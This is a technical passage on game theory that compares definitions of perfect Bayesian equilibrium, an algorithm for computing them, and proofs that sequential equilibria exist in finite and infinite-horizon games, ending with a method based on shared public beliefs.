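So players must expect one another to follow the equilibrium strategies from any history that the player on the move considers possible. The second condition imposes no restriction at other histories. In the investment game, B is sure that A has invested, so nothing restricts what $\zeta$ assigns to B's choice after A stays out. C may therefore hold any belief in both versions of the game. After the report, for example, C may believe that both firms stayed out.

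The definition amounts to letting trembles, or mistakes, at different information sets be correlated. Merotto and Wolitzky allow this because players may suspect something the model leaves out. For example, if B fails to invest, C may wonder whether a shock has hit A and B's shared market, or whether A and B have been talking.

Even this permissive condition excludes some beliefs. Suppose A or B has deviated, and C, who knows which, in effect tosses a fair coin. D sees the result but not who deviated. The condition requires D to assign the same probability to A having deviated after heads as after tails. A weaker concept, George Mailath's "almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium", allows D to believe after heads that A deviated and after tails that B did, because neither of D's information sets comes before the other.

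Writing out a conditional probability system is laborious. The investment game has only 8 complete plays, but a system for it contains 65,280 conditional probabilities, one for each pair of an event and a nonempty conditioning event. Merotto and Wolitzky prove that two numbers per history are enough. One is a whole-number rank $r_h$, which measures how far players must depart from their original theory of the game before $h$ becomes possible. The other is a positive probability $p_h$ relative to histories of the same rank. At each information set,

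$$\mu(h\mid h^i)=\frac{p_h}{\sum p_{h'}}\quad\text{if } h \text{ has the lowest rank there, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where the sum covers the histories of lowest rank. The rank never falls as play goes on. From any history that the player on the move considers possible, an action the strategy excludes raises the rank, while any other action leaves it unchanged and multiplies $p_h$ by the action's probability. To have C believe with probability 2/3 that A stayed out along with B, for example, one can give "only B stayed out" and "both stayed out" rank 1, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

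Every sequential equilibrium meets the definition, so every finite game has an equilibrium that meets it. Every equilibrium that meets the definition is also subgame perfect. The definition coincides with an earlier proposal by Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely, who put the conditional probabilities on strategy profiles instead of complete plays. Merotto and Wolitzky consider it straightforward to extend the definition to infinite games, but they call existence there "a subtle issue" and prove no theorem about it.

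### Updating separately about separate choices

Watson takes the opposite view of correlation. His condition, "plain consistency", says that if a player thinks two parts of the strategy profile are independent, a surprise about one part should not change the player's beliefs about the other.

To state it, Watson describes a player's belief at a private history $k$ as a probability distribution $p^k$ over complete strategy profiles. Divide each profile into a part $s_L$, such as A's choice, and the remainder $s_{-L}$. Let $k'$ be the same player's next private history. Suppose that at $k$ the player gives positive probability to a set of profiles $Y_L\times Y_{-L}$ and regards the two parts as independent within it. Take some $s_{-L}$ in $Y_{-L}$ that the player considers possible at $k'$, together with an element of $Y_L$. If $s_{-L}$ leads to $k'$ in combination with every element of $Y_L$,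 the player has learned nothing that distinguishes between those elements. Plain consistency then requires

$$p^{k'}\big(X_L\times\{s_{-L}\}\mid Y_L\times\{s_{-L}\}\big)=p^{k}\big(X_L\times Y_{-L}\mid Y_L\times Y_{-L}\big)$$

for every subset $X_L$ of $Y_L$.

When C sees B stay out, it learns nothing about A, so it must still be certain that A invested. The report is harder to handle because C learns from it only that at least one firm stayed out. But if B stayed out, the report would have arrived whatever A did, so conditional on B staying out, C must still believe that A invested. The same argument applies with the firms exchanged, so C gives probability zero to both having stayed out. A simpler, "moderate" form of the condition covers only information that can be split into a separate statement about each part. It determines C's belief when C sees B stay out, but not when C receives the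 report.

Plain consistency also fixes probabilities that other definitions leave open. In one of Watson's games, player 2 takes three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 has to move after an unexpected move by player 1 and knows only that player 2 did not take the first action. Plain consistency requires player 3 to assign probability 1/4 to the second action and 3/4 to the third. Bonanno's definition requires only that both have positive probability, and a common conditional probability system does not require even that.

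Watson's main application is to games in which one player designs what others learn. In the earlier example, a sender chooses a test without knowing the state. Plain consistency means that the choice of test alone cannot change the receiver's belief about the state, and in every equilibrium the sender chooses its best test.

That example has a continuum of possible tests, and plain consistency extends to such games. The left-hand side of the formula conditions on a single $s_{-L}$, which may now have probability zero. Watson replaces it with the ratio $\kappa_L(X_L,s_{-L})/\kappa_L(Y_L,s_{-L})$, where $\kappa_L$ is a family of conditional distributions that reproduces the player's belief at $k'$ when averaged over $s_{-L}$:

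$$p^{k'}(X_L\times X_{-L})=\int_{X_{-L}}\kappa_L(X_L,s_{-L})\,p^{k'}_{-L}(ds_{-L}).$$

Watson proves no general existence theorem for infinite games, but he sketches an argument for one class of signalling games. These games have finitely many types, intervals of actions, and continuous payoffs in which higher types and actions reinforce one another. He first finds the sender's best action for each type, assuming the other players will hold the belief that is worst for the sender. He then restricts the types to this finite list of actions and finds an equilibrium by taking limits of trembles, as in a finite game. Any action not on the list triggers the worst belief, so no type wants to choose it.

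In finite games, even the moderate form implies subgame perfection, and every sequential equilibrium satisfies the full form. Plain consistency does not imply a common conditional probability system, nor is it implied by one. It restricts each player's beliefs separately, from one private history to the next, so two players may explain the same event differently. Merotto and Wolitzky show that it even allows one player's explanation of an earlier deviation to depend on another player's later, unrelated randomisation, much as in the coin example.

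### Optimal play under every reasonable belief

All the definitions so far let the analyst choose an off-path belief that supports the equilibrium. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that an equilibrium is supposed to be a self-enforcing convention, and no convention could form about what to believe at information sets that players never reach. Under Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium, a player's action must be optimal under every reasonable belief.

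A reasonable belief here assumes no more deviations than it needs. Take a strategy profile $\sigma$ and a set $D$ of actions, and let $\sigma^D$ be the profile in which players take the actions in $D$ for certain and otherwise follow $\sigma$. The set $D$ is minimally sufficient for an information set if play reaches it with positive probability under $\sigma^D$ but not under $\sigma^{D'}$ for any smaller set $D'$ contained in $D$. The profile is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if

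$$U_i(\sigma^{D})\ \ge\ U_i(\sigma^{D\cup\{a\}})$$

for every player $i$, every information set of that player, every action $a$ available there and every minimally sufficient $D$.

When C sees B stay out, the only minimally sufficient set contains only B's deviation, so C must reply as if A had invested. The report has two minimal explanations, either that A alone stayed out or that B alone did. In both cases C gains 1/2 by investing, so the equilibrium still holds. It would fail if C had to name the firm that stayed out and was rewarded for being right, because no choice is best under both explanations.

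Milchtaich proves that a profile passes this test exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every belief system that independent trembles could produce. Few familiar equilibria pass. In the education model, for example, no equilibrium in which both types of worker choose the same education level passes, because the employer could just as well treat any other level as a sign of high productivity.

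Some finite games have no such equilibrium. In one example, player 1 has a strictly dominant option to stay out. If player 1 moved left or right instead, player 2 would want to match the move but could not see it. No reply is best under both the belief that player 1 moved left and the belief that player 1 moved right. The reply doesn't affect the outcome, since player 1 stays out. Milchtaich therefore also defines a set-valued version, the agnostic sequential polyequilibrium, which can leave player 2's reply open and still predict that player 1 stays out. A strategy can be excluded from the set only if some strategy in the set does at least as well at every information set, whatever the other players do within the set and whichever reasonable belief the player holds. This version always exists because the set of all strategy profiles qualifies.

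Milchtaich's version can still make sharp predictions. Suppose a dollar is in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which and offers to sell the information at a price $p$. Player 2 can pay, or refuse and open one box, choosing it directly or by tossing a coin. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 can earn any amount from 0 to 1/2, because player 2 may take any unexpected price as proof that the money is in the blue box. In Milchtaich's version, player 2 cannot rely on that belief. Paying gives player 2 $1-p$ and tossing a coin gives 1/2 on average, so player 2 has no sound reason to rule out paying any price below 1/2. The only payoff this version can predict for player 1 is 1/2.

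Milchtaich's definition uses no trembles and applies unchanged to games with a continuum of actions. A continuum of chance outcomes is a problem, because each outcome has probability zero and may therefore count as a sign that someone deviated. Milchtaich proves no existence theorem for infinite games except the trivial one for the set-valued version.

### Independence and shared explanations

The table shows what C may believe in the investment game, and whether a second firm with the same information as C would have to hold the same belief.

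| Definition | C sees B stay out | C learns that at least one of A and B stayed out | Second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak version | anything about A | anything | may disagree |
| Merotto and Wolitzky | anything about A | anything | must agree |
| Bonanno | anything about A | exactly one did, with any odds on which | must agree |
| Watson (full form) | A invested | exactly one did, with any odds on which | may disagree |
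| Sequential equilibrium | A invested | exactly one did, with any odds on which | must agree |
| Milchtaich | A invested | C's action must be optimal both if A alone did and if B alone did | no belief specified |

Whether beliefs about different players should be independent depends partly on how one interprets a deviation. C learns nothing about A from B's deviation if it is a slip or a private decision, but may learn a good deal if it results from something missing from the model. Merotto and Wolitzky adopt the second interpretation only in part. C may suspect that a shock has changed what A and B did, yet must believe that it will not affect what anyone does next. They acknowledge this and point to an older model in which shocks can affect later play, but that model is so permissive that its equilibria need not be subgame perfect. An analyst who takes the shock seriously can add it to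 the game as a chance move. Allowing correlation everywhere also causes a problem in the games Watson studies, because a sender's choice can again reveal a state that the sender has never observed.

Whether players must share one explanation seems to matter less. Merotto and Wolitzky assume a common system mainly to simplify notation, and they describe a version in which each player has their own. Milchtaich raises the more basic question of why an equilibrium should depend on any particular explanation. The usual, practical answer is that a concept that rules out every equilibrium in some finite games, and all the pooling equilibria of the education model, is hard to use as a general standard, though it is a good test of how much a given result depends on convenient beliefs.

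### Checking and computing an equilibrium

To use a definition, an analyst must be able to check whether an assessment satisfies it, and the definitions differ in what this check requires. For sequential equilibrium, the analyst must find a suitable sequence of trembles or prove that none exists. Bonanno's definition requires a ranking without contradictions, and Merotto and Wolitzky's requires two numbers for each history. Plain consistency in its full form requires checking every pair of consecutive information sets and every relevant set of strategies. Merotto and Wolitzky consider this a drawback, while Watson expects analysts to impose the condition only where their argument depends on it.

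Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, chose Bonanno's definition for their algorithm for two-player finite games. The algorithm modifies counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games such as poker. The standard method goes through the game many times. At each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done (the action's regret) and shifts probability towards the actions with the largest totals. It weights these regrets by the probability that the opponent's play reaches the information set, so information sets off path get little weight.

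The new algorithm, PBE-CFR, drops that weight and computes payoffs at every information set from the player's current belief, as if play had arrived there. After each round it rebuilds the plausibility ranking from the new strategies. It then sets beliefs by Bayes' rule on path, and off path divides probability equally among the most plausible histories. For zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds a player with $|A|$ actions at an information set can gain at most

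$$\frac{\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{T}}$$

by changing action there, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs.

The equal division is hard to reconcile with Bonanno's full definition. Suppose player 1 deviates, and then a chance move that player 2 does not see goes left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. Both histories are equally plausible, so the algorithm as described gives each a probability of 1/2, but Bonanno's condition requires 1/3 and 2/3. Konicki and colleagues state a definition that requires Bayes' rule only at information sets reached with positive probability, and the algorithm satisfies it. They also assert that the algorithm's output meets Bonanno's fuller condition.

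They tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from two sizes of a variant of the card game Goofspiel with hidden chance events. These games were not zero-sum, so the convergence proof does not cover them. With payoffs of around 10, the largest gain from changing one action averaged 0.0104 in the smaller size and 0.0113 in the larger after 500 rounds, and 0.0073 and 0.0096 after 5,000. These errors are small, but ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30 and 15 per cent, whereas an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ would have fallen by 68 per cent. Running times were usually longer than for the standard method but of the same order of magnitude.

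Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm in a procedure for games too large to write down. The procedure builds a simplified model of the game by adding strategies that do well against the current model's equilibrium. In a Goofspiel variant, the models mostly improved faster with perfect Bayesian equilibria than with ordinary Nash equilibria. In a bargaining game, neither had a clear advantage. The researchers suggest this is because most information sets in the bargaining models contained a single history, which left the players with little to form beliefs about.

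## Sequential equilibrium, and why finite games always have one

Most definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allow every sequential equilibrium and usually some other assessments. A proof that finite games have sequential equilibria therefore also shows that they have perfect Bayesian equilibria under those definitions. The proof is short, but it relies on finiteness at almost every step.

### Beliefs as limits of Bayes' rule

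In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) derived off-path beliefs from completely mixed profiles, which give every available action positive probability at every private history. If every chance move also has positive probability, play can reach every private history, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.

An assessment $(\sigma,\mu)$ is consistent if there is a sequence of completely mixed profiles $\sigma^n$, with beliefs $\mu^n(h_t\mid h_t^i)=P^{\sigma^n}(h_t\mid h_t^i)$ given by Bayes' rule, such that $\sigma^n\to\sigma$ and $\mu^n\to\mu$. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational. Only the limit has to be optimal, and the profiles $\sigma^n$ are used only to generate beliefs.

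Take the entry game with two plant sizes, in the version where the incumbent gains 1 by fighting a small plant and loses 1 by fighting a large one. The entrant's strategy is to stay out. Suppose first that it trembles towards each plant with probability $\varepsilon$. An incumbent that sees entry then assigns the large plant a probability of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon}=\frac12 .$$

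If the entrant instead builds large with probability $\varepsilon$ and small with probability $\varepsilon^2$, the incumbent's belief in a large plant is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\longrightarrow 1 .$$

Both sequences converge to staying out for certain, but they give different beliefs. Trembles of $\alpha\varepsilon$ and $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$ give a belief of $\alpha$, so consistency allows any belief here.

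Sequential rationality then excludes some of them, because an incumbent that is sure the plant is large would acquiesce, so the entrant would enter. With a belief of 1/2 the incumbent is indifferent, so it may fight with probability 1/2 or more, which is enough to keep the entrant out.

The resulting equilibrium is not very convincing, because the incumbent has to believe that an entrant is at least as likely to have built the small plant as the large one, even though the small plant earns the entrant 1/4 less whatever the incumbent does. Consistency depends on the structure of the tree and not on anyone's payoffs, as Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) point out in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, so it doesn't exclude this belief.

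The equilibrium disappears if the tree splits the entrant's choice into two decisions, first whether to enter and then which plant to build. Sequential rationality now applies to the second decision too, so the entrant's strategy must build large after entry. If the entrant trembles towards entry with probability $\varepsilon$ and towards a small plant with probability $\delta$, the incumbent believes the plant is large with probability $\varepsilon(1-\delta)/\varepsilon=1-\delta$, which tends to 1. The incumbent therefore acquiesces, so the entrant enters. Sequential equilibrium can thus give different predictions for two trees that differ only in whether one player makes a choice in one step or two.

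### What a sequence of trembles can express

Kreps and Wilson also claimed that consistent beliefs are "structurally consistent", meaning that for each information set, some strategy profile, not necessarily the equilibrium one, would reach it and produce the belief there by Bayes' rule. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that the claim is false.

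The investment game from the last section provides a simple case. Firms A and B are both supposed to invest, and firm C learns that at least one of them stayed out. If A stays out with probability $a$ and B, independently, with probability $b$, the three possible explanations have probabilities

$$a(1-b)\ \text{(only A)},\qquad (1-a)b\ \text{(only B)},\qquad ab\ \text{(both)}.$$

When $a=b=\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, C's belief tends to 1/2 on A alone, 1/2 on B alone and 0 on both together. No fixed $a$ and $b$ produce this belief, because putting 0 on both together requires $ab=0$. Then $a$ or $b$ is zero, so A alone or B alone also has probability zero. A single alternative theory of what the players did therefore cannot always replace the sequence of trembles.

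The sequence also makes the definition awkward to check, since an analyst cannot try out every possible one. Graf and colleagues avoid the search by building on a result of Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny, which turns consistency into finitely many polynomial equations in the strategies and beliefs. Sequential rationality can take the same form. Write $k$ for a private history, $V_i(a\mid k)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff from taking action $a$ there, and $V_i(k)$ for the expected payoff from following $\sigma$. For every $k$ and $a$, the conditions are

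$$V_i(a\mid k)-V_i(k)\le 0,\qquad \sigma(a\mid k)\,\big(V_i(a\mid k)-V_i(k)\big)=0 .$$

The first condition rules out a better action, and the second requires every action in use to be a best one. If beliefs are consistent, it is enough to check these conditions at one private history at a time.

A game can have infinitely many sequential equilibria, so the program of Graf and colleagues describes them by giving each variable a range that depends only on the variables before it. In the one-step entry game, let $q$ be the probability the incumbent assigns to the plant being small, and $f$ the probability that the incumbent fights. In one solution the entrant builds large, with $q=0$ and $f=0$. In the others the entrant stays out, and either $q=1/2$ with $f$ anywhere from 1/2 to 1, or $q>1/2$ with $f=1$.

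### Selten's trembling hand

The idea of trembles comes from Selten, who wanted to close the gaps that subgame perfection leaves. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1974) called the earlier use of "perfect" premature and redefined the term. A profile $\sigma$ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if there are completely mixed profiles $\sigma^n\to\sigma$ such that, for every $n$, the behaviour $\sigma$ specifies at each private history is optimal against $\sigma^n$ itself.

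Sequential equilibrium is weaker than trembling-hand perfection because it requires optimality only against the limit. Suppose two players simultaneously choose "top" or "bottom", and each gets 1 if both choose top and 0 otherwise. Both choosing bottom is a Nash equilibrium, and also a sequential equilibrium because there are no earlier moves to hold beliefs about. But it is not trembling-hand perfect, because if the other player chooses top with any positive probability $\delta$, top earns $\delta$ and bottom earns 0.

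Selten's trembles occur separately at each private history, as if a different agent of the player acted at each one. Trembles between complete plans would not be enough. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives payoffs (1, 1), with player 1's listed first, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives (0, 2), or pass back. If player 2 passes, player 1 chooses between (2, 0) and (3, 3).

Suppose player 1 plans to stop at once, but trembles much more often towards the plan "pass, then choose (2, 0)" than towards "pass, then choose (3, 3)". Then player 2 does best to stop, so player 1 does best to stop at once. But player 1 would never choose (2, 0) over (3, 3) at the last move. If the agent at that move has to choose optimally, it takes (3, 3), so player 2 passes and player 1 passes too.

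Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium becomes a sequential equilibrium when paired with the limits of the beliefs that its trembles generate. Conversely, Kreps and Wilson showed that, for almost all payoffs on a given game tree, almost every sequential equilibrium has trembling-hand perfect strategies. In 1994, Lawrence Blume and William Zame strengthened "almost every" to "every". The game with top and bottom is an exception because it depends on exact ties between payoffs.

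### The existence proof

Take a finite game with perfect recall in which every chance move has positive probability. As in Selten's definition, assign each private history $k$ to a separate agent with the payoff of the player $i$ who moves there. Choose $\eta>0$ smaller than one divided by the largest number of actions available at any private history. Require every agent to play each action with probability at least $\eta$, and let $\Sigma^\eta$ be the set of profiles that meet this requirement.

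The next step is to find an equilibrium within $\Sigma^\eta$, which can be done with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Let $X$ be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space, and let $F$ assign to each point $x$ of $X$ a nonempty, convex subset $F(x)$ of $X$. Suppose also that $F$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $x^m\to x$, $y^m\to y$ and each $y^m$ belongs to $F(x^m)$, then $y$ belongs to $F(x)$. The theorem states that some point $x^*$ then belongs to $F(x^*)$.

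Let $X=\Sigma^\eta$, and let $F(\sigma)$ contain every profile in which each agent responds optimally to $\sigma$, subject to the minimum probability. The conditions hold for the following reasons:

- $\Sigma^\eta$ is compact because a profile is a finite list of probabilities and the constraints define a closed and bounded set of such lists. It is convex because an average of two profiles that respect the minimum also respects it.
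- $F(\sigma)$ is nonempty because a continuous payoff has a maximum on a compact set. It is convex because an agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so any mixture of two optimal choices is optimal.
- The graph is closed because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, and therefore continuous. If $y^m$ does at least as well against $x^m$ as each alternative, the inequality remains true in the limit.

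Kakutani's theorem thus gives a profile $\sigma^\eta$ in which every agent responds optimally to the others under the constraint. So far this is optimality as seen from the start of the game. But play reaches every $k$ with positive probability, and under perfect recall the agent at $k$ cannot affect that probability. If that agent changes its behaviour to $\tau_k$, the payoff from the start is

$$U_i(\tau_k,\sigma^\eta_{-k})=C+P^{\sigma^\eta}(k)\sum_a \tau_k(a)\,V_i(a\mid k),$$

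where $C$ comes from the paths that avoid $k$, and $V_i(a\mid k)$ uses the beliefs given by Bayes' rule. The agent therefore maximises its conditional payoff as well. Any action it plays with probability above $\eta$ must have the highest $V_i(a\mid k)$.

Let the minimum shrink along a sequence $\eta_n\to 0$. For each $n$, this gives a completely mixed profile $\sigma^n$ and Bayes beliefs $\mu^n$, which together form a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Every sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence, and its limit $(\sigma,\mu)$ is consistent by construction.

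It remains to check that the limit is optimal. Suppose $\sigma(a\mid k)>0$. Far enough along the subsequence, $\sigma^n(a\mid k)$ exceeds $\eta_n$, so

$$V_i^n(a\mid k)\ \ge\ V_i^n(b\mid k)\qquad\text{for every other action } b .$$

Both sides are finite sums of products of strategies, beliefs and payoffs, so they converge and the inequality holds in the limit. No player can gain by changing a single action, and since the beliefs are consistent, none can gain by a longer deviation either. The limit is a sequential equilibrium, and its strategies are also trembling-hand perfect.

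The one-step entry game illustrates the construction. A large plant always earns more than a small one, so the constrained entrant builds small with the minimum probability, $\eta$. In one constrained equilibrium, it builds large with probability $1-2\eta$, and the incumbent acquiesces as often as it can. In the others, the entrant also builds large with probability $\eta$. The incumbent then believes each plant is equally likely, is indifferent, and fights with some probability between 1/2 and $1-\eta$. As $\eta \to 0$, these constrained equilibria converge to the equilibrium with entry and to those in which the entrant stays out and $q=1/2$. The equilibria with $q>1/2$ are limits only if the minimum probability is higher for the small plant than for the large one.

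| Step in the proof | Where it uses finiteness |
|---|---|
| Every action has probability at least $\eta$ | With infinitely many actions, these minimum probabilities would add up to more than 1. |
| The set of profiles is compact | A profile is a finite list of numbers. With a continuum of signals it is a function, and a sequence of functions need not have a convergent subsequence in any useful sense. |
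| Expected payoffs are continuous | Payoffs are polynomials in finitely many probabilities. In an infinite game a small change in behaviour can change what later players learn. |
| A subsequence converges to an assessment | The limit is again a finite list. In an infinite game the limit of play may be something that no strategy profile produces. |
| Limit behaviour is optimal given limit beliefs | Bayes' rule gives every belief along the sequence, and conditional payoffs are finite sums. |

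Every finite game with perfect recall therefore has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium under any definition that all sequential equilibria satisfy. This covers every definition discussed so far, though not Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium, which is stronger than sequential equilibrium.

The modeller must also decide whether nature may tremble towards any chance moves that have probability zero. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, shows that allowing such trembles enlarges the set of sequential equilibria. For instance, entrants who see an unexpected fight could then conclude that the incumbent is strong, even if nature makes it strong with probability zero.

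### The same concept without beliefs

Myerson and Reny found a way to describe sequential equilibrium strategies without mentioning beliefs. In a finite game, call a completely mixed profile $\sigma$ a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if, at every private history, no player can raise the conditional expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h_t^i)\ \le\ U_i(\sigma\mid h_t^i)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } i,\ h_t^i \text{ and } \sigma_i' .$$

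The payoffs are defined without a separate belief system because play reaches every private history with positive probability. By their Theorem 6.4, a profile is part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there are conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibria in completely mixed strategies arbitrarily close to it.

A sequential equilibrium is the limit of the trembled profiles that generate its beliefs. Because conditional payoffs are continuous and there are finitely many private histories, late enough in this sequence no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating at any private history. Conversely, if conditional $\varepsilon_n$-equilibria converge to a profile $\sigma$ as $\varepsilon_n\to 0$, their Bayes beliefs converge along a subsequence, and in the limit no player can gain by deviating at any private history.

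The conditional test matters because the ordinary definition of $\varepsilon$-equilibrium uses only expected payoffs from the start of the game. In the original game with two plant sizes, fighting gives the incumbent 1 less than not fighting, whichever plant it faces. Suppose the entrant enters by mistake with probability $\delta$. From the start of the game, a plan to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by only $\delta$, so it passes the ordinary test when $\delta\le\varepsilon$. Given entry, the loss is 1, so the plan fails the conditional test for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

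The allowance $\varepsilon$ also explains the difference from Selten's concept. If both players choose bottom in the simultaneous game and each trembles towards top with probability $\delta$, a player would gain at most $\delta$ by switching to top. That gain is within any fixed $\varepsilon$ once $\delta$ is small enough, but Selten's exact test would reject bottom.

Myerson and Reny had not seen the characterisation in earlier work. It is useful because the inequality still makes sense for any set of signals that has positive probability, even when each single signal has probability zero. Myerson and Reny, like Greinecker and colleagues, start from it to define equilibria in infinite games, which require a substitute for completely mixed strategies.

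### Infinitely many periods

An infinite horizon causes far less trouble than a continuum of actions. Players can still tremble towards every action, and with finitely many actions and signals in each period there are only countably many private histories. Any sequence of assessments therefore has a subsequence that converges at every private history. To find it, one chooses a subsequence that converges at the first private history, then a subsequence of that one that also converges at the second, and so on, and takes the nth term of the nth subsequence for each n.

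However, when strategies converge, their payoffs may not converge to the payoff of the limit strategy. Suppose a single player can stop in any period $t$ and receive $1-1/t$, or never stop and receive 0. Waiting one more period before stopping is always better, so there is no optimal strategy. As $n$ grows, the plans "stop in period $n$" converge at every private history to "never stop". Their payoffs approach 1, but the payoff from never stopping is 0.

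Continuity at infinity excludes such cases. Let $w^m$ be the largest difference in any player's payoff between two complete plays that agree in all periods before $m$. The game is continuous at infinity if $w^m\to 0$ as $m\to\infty$. Discounting is the usual reason for this to hold. If payoffs in each period lie between $-M$ and $M$ and the payoff in period $t$ has weight $\beta^t$, with $0<\beta<1$, then

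$$w^m\ \le\ \sum_{t=m}^{\infty}2M\beta^t=\frac{2M\beta^m}{1-\beta}.$$

For $M=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound is $20\cdot 0.9^m$, so nothing that happens from period 73 onwards can change a player's payoff by as much as 0.01.

*Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983, reprinted 2008) relates the equilibria of infinite-horizon games to approximate equilibria of games cut off after finitely many periods. He and Sun (2020) credit the 1983 paper with showing that subgame-perfect equilibria exist when the horizon is infinite and action sets are finite. The method also works for sequential equilibrium.

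To prove existence, we cut the game off by making every player take some fixed action from period $m$ onwards. The cut-off game is finite, so it has a sequential equilibrium. In the full game, a player can gain at most $w^m$ by deviating from this equilibrium, because the later periods cannot add more than that. We then let $m$ grow and take a subsequence of these equilibria that converges at every private history. The possible gain from deviating at each private history goes to zero, and continuity at infinity makes the payoffs converge, so the limit is an exact equilibrium.

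Obtaining every equilibrium of the infinite game as a limit requires approximate equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain cooperation forever by threatening to defect after any defection. With a known last period, the only exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect throughout. But if players follow the cooperative strategies until a distant last period, they can gain only by defecting near the end, and that gain is tiny after discounting. The strategies are therefore an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking as the horizon grows.

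Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, combine this method with a finite grid of actions. In their market, traders take turns announcing a prediction of a security's value, and may first buy a private signal about it. A scoring rule $s$ rewards a trader for improving on the previous announcement. The payoff in period $k$ is

$$\beta^k\big(s(y_k,x^*)-s(y_{k-1},x^*)-\text{cost of the signal}\big),$$

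where $y_k$ is the announcement and $x^*$ the true value. For a suitable class of securities, they prove that announcements converge to the true value in every Nash equilibrium. This result would be empty if there were no equilibrium, and the finite proof does not apply because traders choose announcements from an interval in infinitely many periods.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev therefore restrict traders to a finite set of evenly spaced announcements and a finite set of signals, each with finitely many possible results. They cut this game off after period $m$ by having every later trader repeat the previous announcement and buy nothing, which earns zero. Each cut-off game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium by Kreps and Wilson's result, and a subsequence of these equilibria converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. The argument needs a small repair, because they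 define $w^m$ with each continuation payoff in the units of its own period, so histories after period $m$ keep their full weight and $w^m$ does not shrink. Discounting all payoffs to the start, as in the payment rule above, makes it shrink.

The grid limits how accurate prices can be. If the security is worth 0.6 and traders can announce only multiples of 0.25, the closest they can get is 0.5. Galanis and Mikhalishchev argue that announcements settle as close to the value traders expect as the grid allows, and that a finer grid reduces the error. But they prove that an equilibrium exists only for the game with a grid. To extend the result to the original market, one would have to show that equilibria on ever finer grids converge to an equilibrium with a continuum of announcements. In some other infinite games, the equilibria on finer grids do not converge to an equilibrium of the infinite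 game.

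## Turning a partially observed game into a game about beliefs

The existence proof for finite games gives no practical way to find an equilibrium in a long game, because it treats all private histories at once and their number grows rapidly with the number of periods. Control engineers have developed a method that handles one period at a time and replaces the history of play with a belief that all the players share. It works well when the players have enough information in common.

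### Why one cannot simply solve backwards

A single controller who cannot see the state has a much easier problem. Let $b_t(x)$ be the probability the controller assigns to state $x$ after the signals and actions so far. After action $a_t$ and signal $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(x')=\frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid x',a_t)\sum_x b_t(x)\,p(x'\mid x,a_t)}{\sum_{x''}q(s_{t+1}\mid x'',a_t)\sum_x b_t(x)\,p(x''\mid x,a_t)} .$$

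The right-hand side contains only the last belief, the last action and the newest signal. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore leave the controller with the same prospects, and it can forget which of them occurred. If $r_t(x,a)$ is the payoff in period $t$, one can start from $V_{T+1}=0$ and work backwards, finding the best action for every possible belief:

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big\{\sum_x b(x)\,r_t(x,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(b')\mid b,a\big]\Big\}.$$

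The belief update depends on the controller's action but not on the plan that led to it, so one can work out how beliefs will change before choosing a plan.

With several players, a belief about the state is no longer enough. Each player must also predict what the others will do, which depends on what those others have seen. Private histories soon become too numerous to list. Suppose two players each have a private type with two possible values, which may change every period, and each chooses between two actions that both can see. By period 10, a player's record contains ten of its own types and nine pairs of actions, so a behaviour strategy has to specify action probabilities for each of $2^{10}\cdot 4^{9}$, or about 268 million, possible private histories.

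If a player's action depends on what it knows, the other players can also learn from that action, which economists call signalling. Their inferences depend on the strategy they think the player is using, and this makes the problem circular. Optimal play in the last period depends on the players' beliefs at that point, but those beliefs depend on strategies for earlier periods, which a calculation working backward from the last period has not yet found.

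### Public beliefs and prescriptions

In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues proposed a way to organise such problems for teams. The method separates what all players know from what each knows privately. An outsider who saw only the common information would have a belief about the private information. Every player can calculate this public belief, whatever else they know.

A prescription $\gamma_t^i$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes each action, for each possible value of the player's private information. An example is "act with probability 0.8 if your type is high and 0.4 if it is low". All players know the prescription, but only player $i$ knows which part of it applies. A strategy then becomes a rule that assigns a prescription to every public belief.

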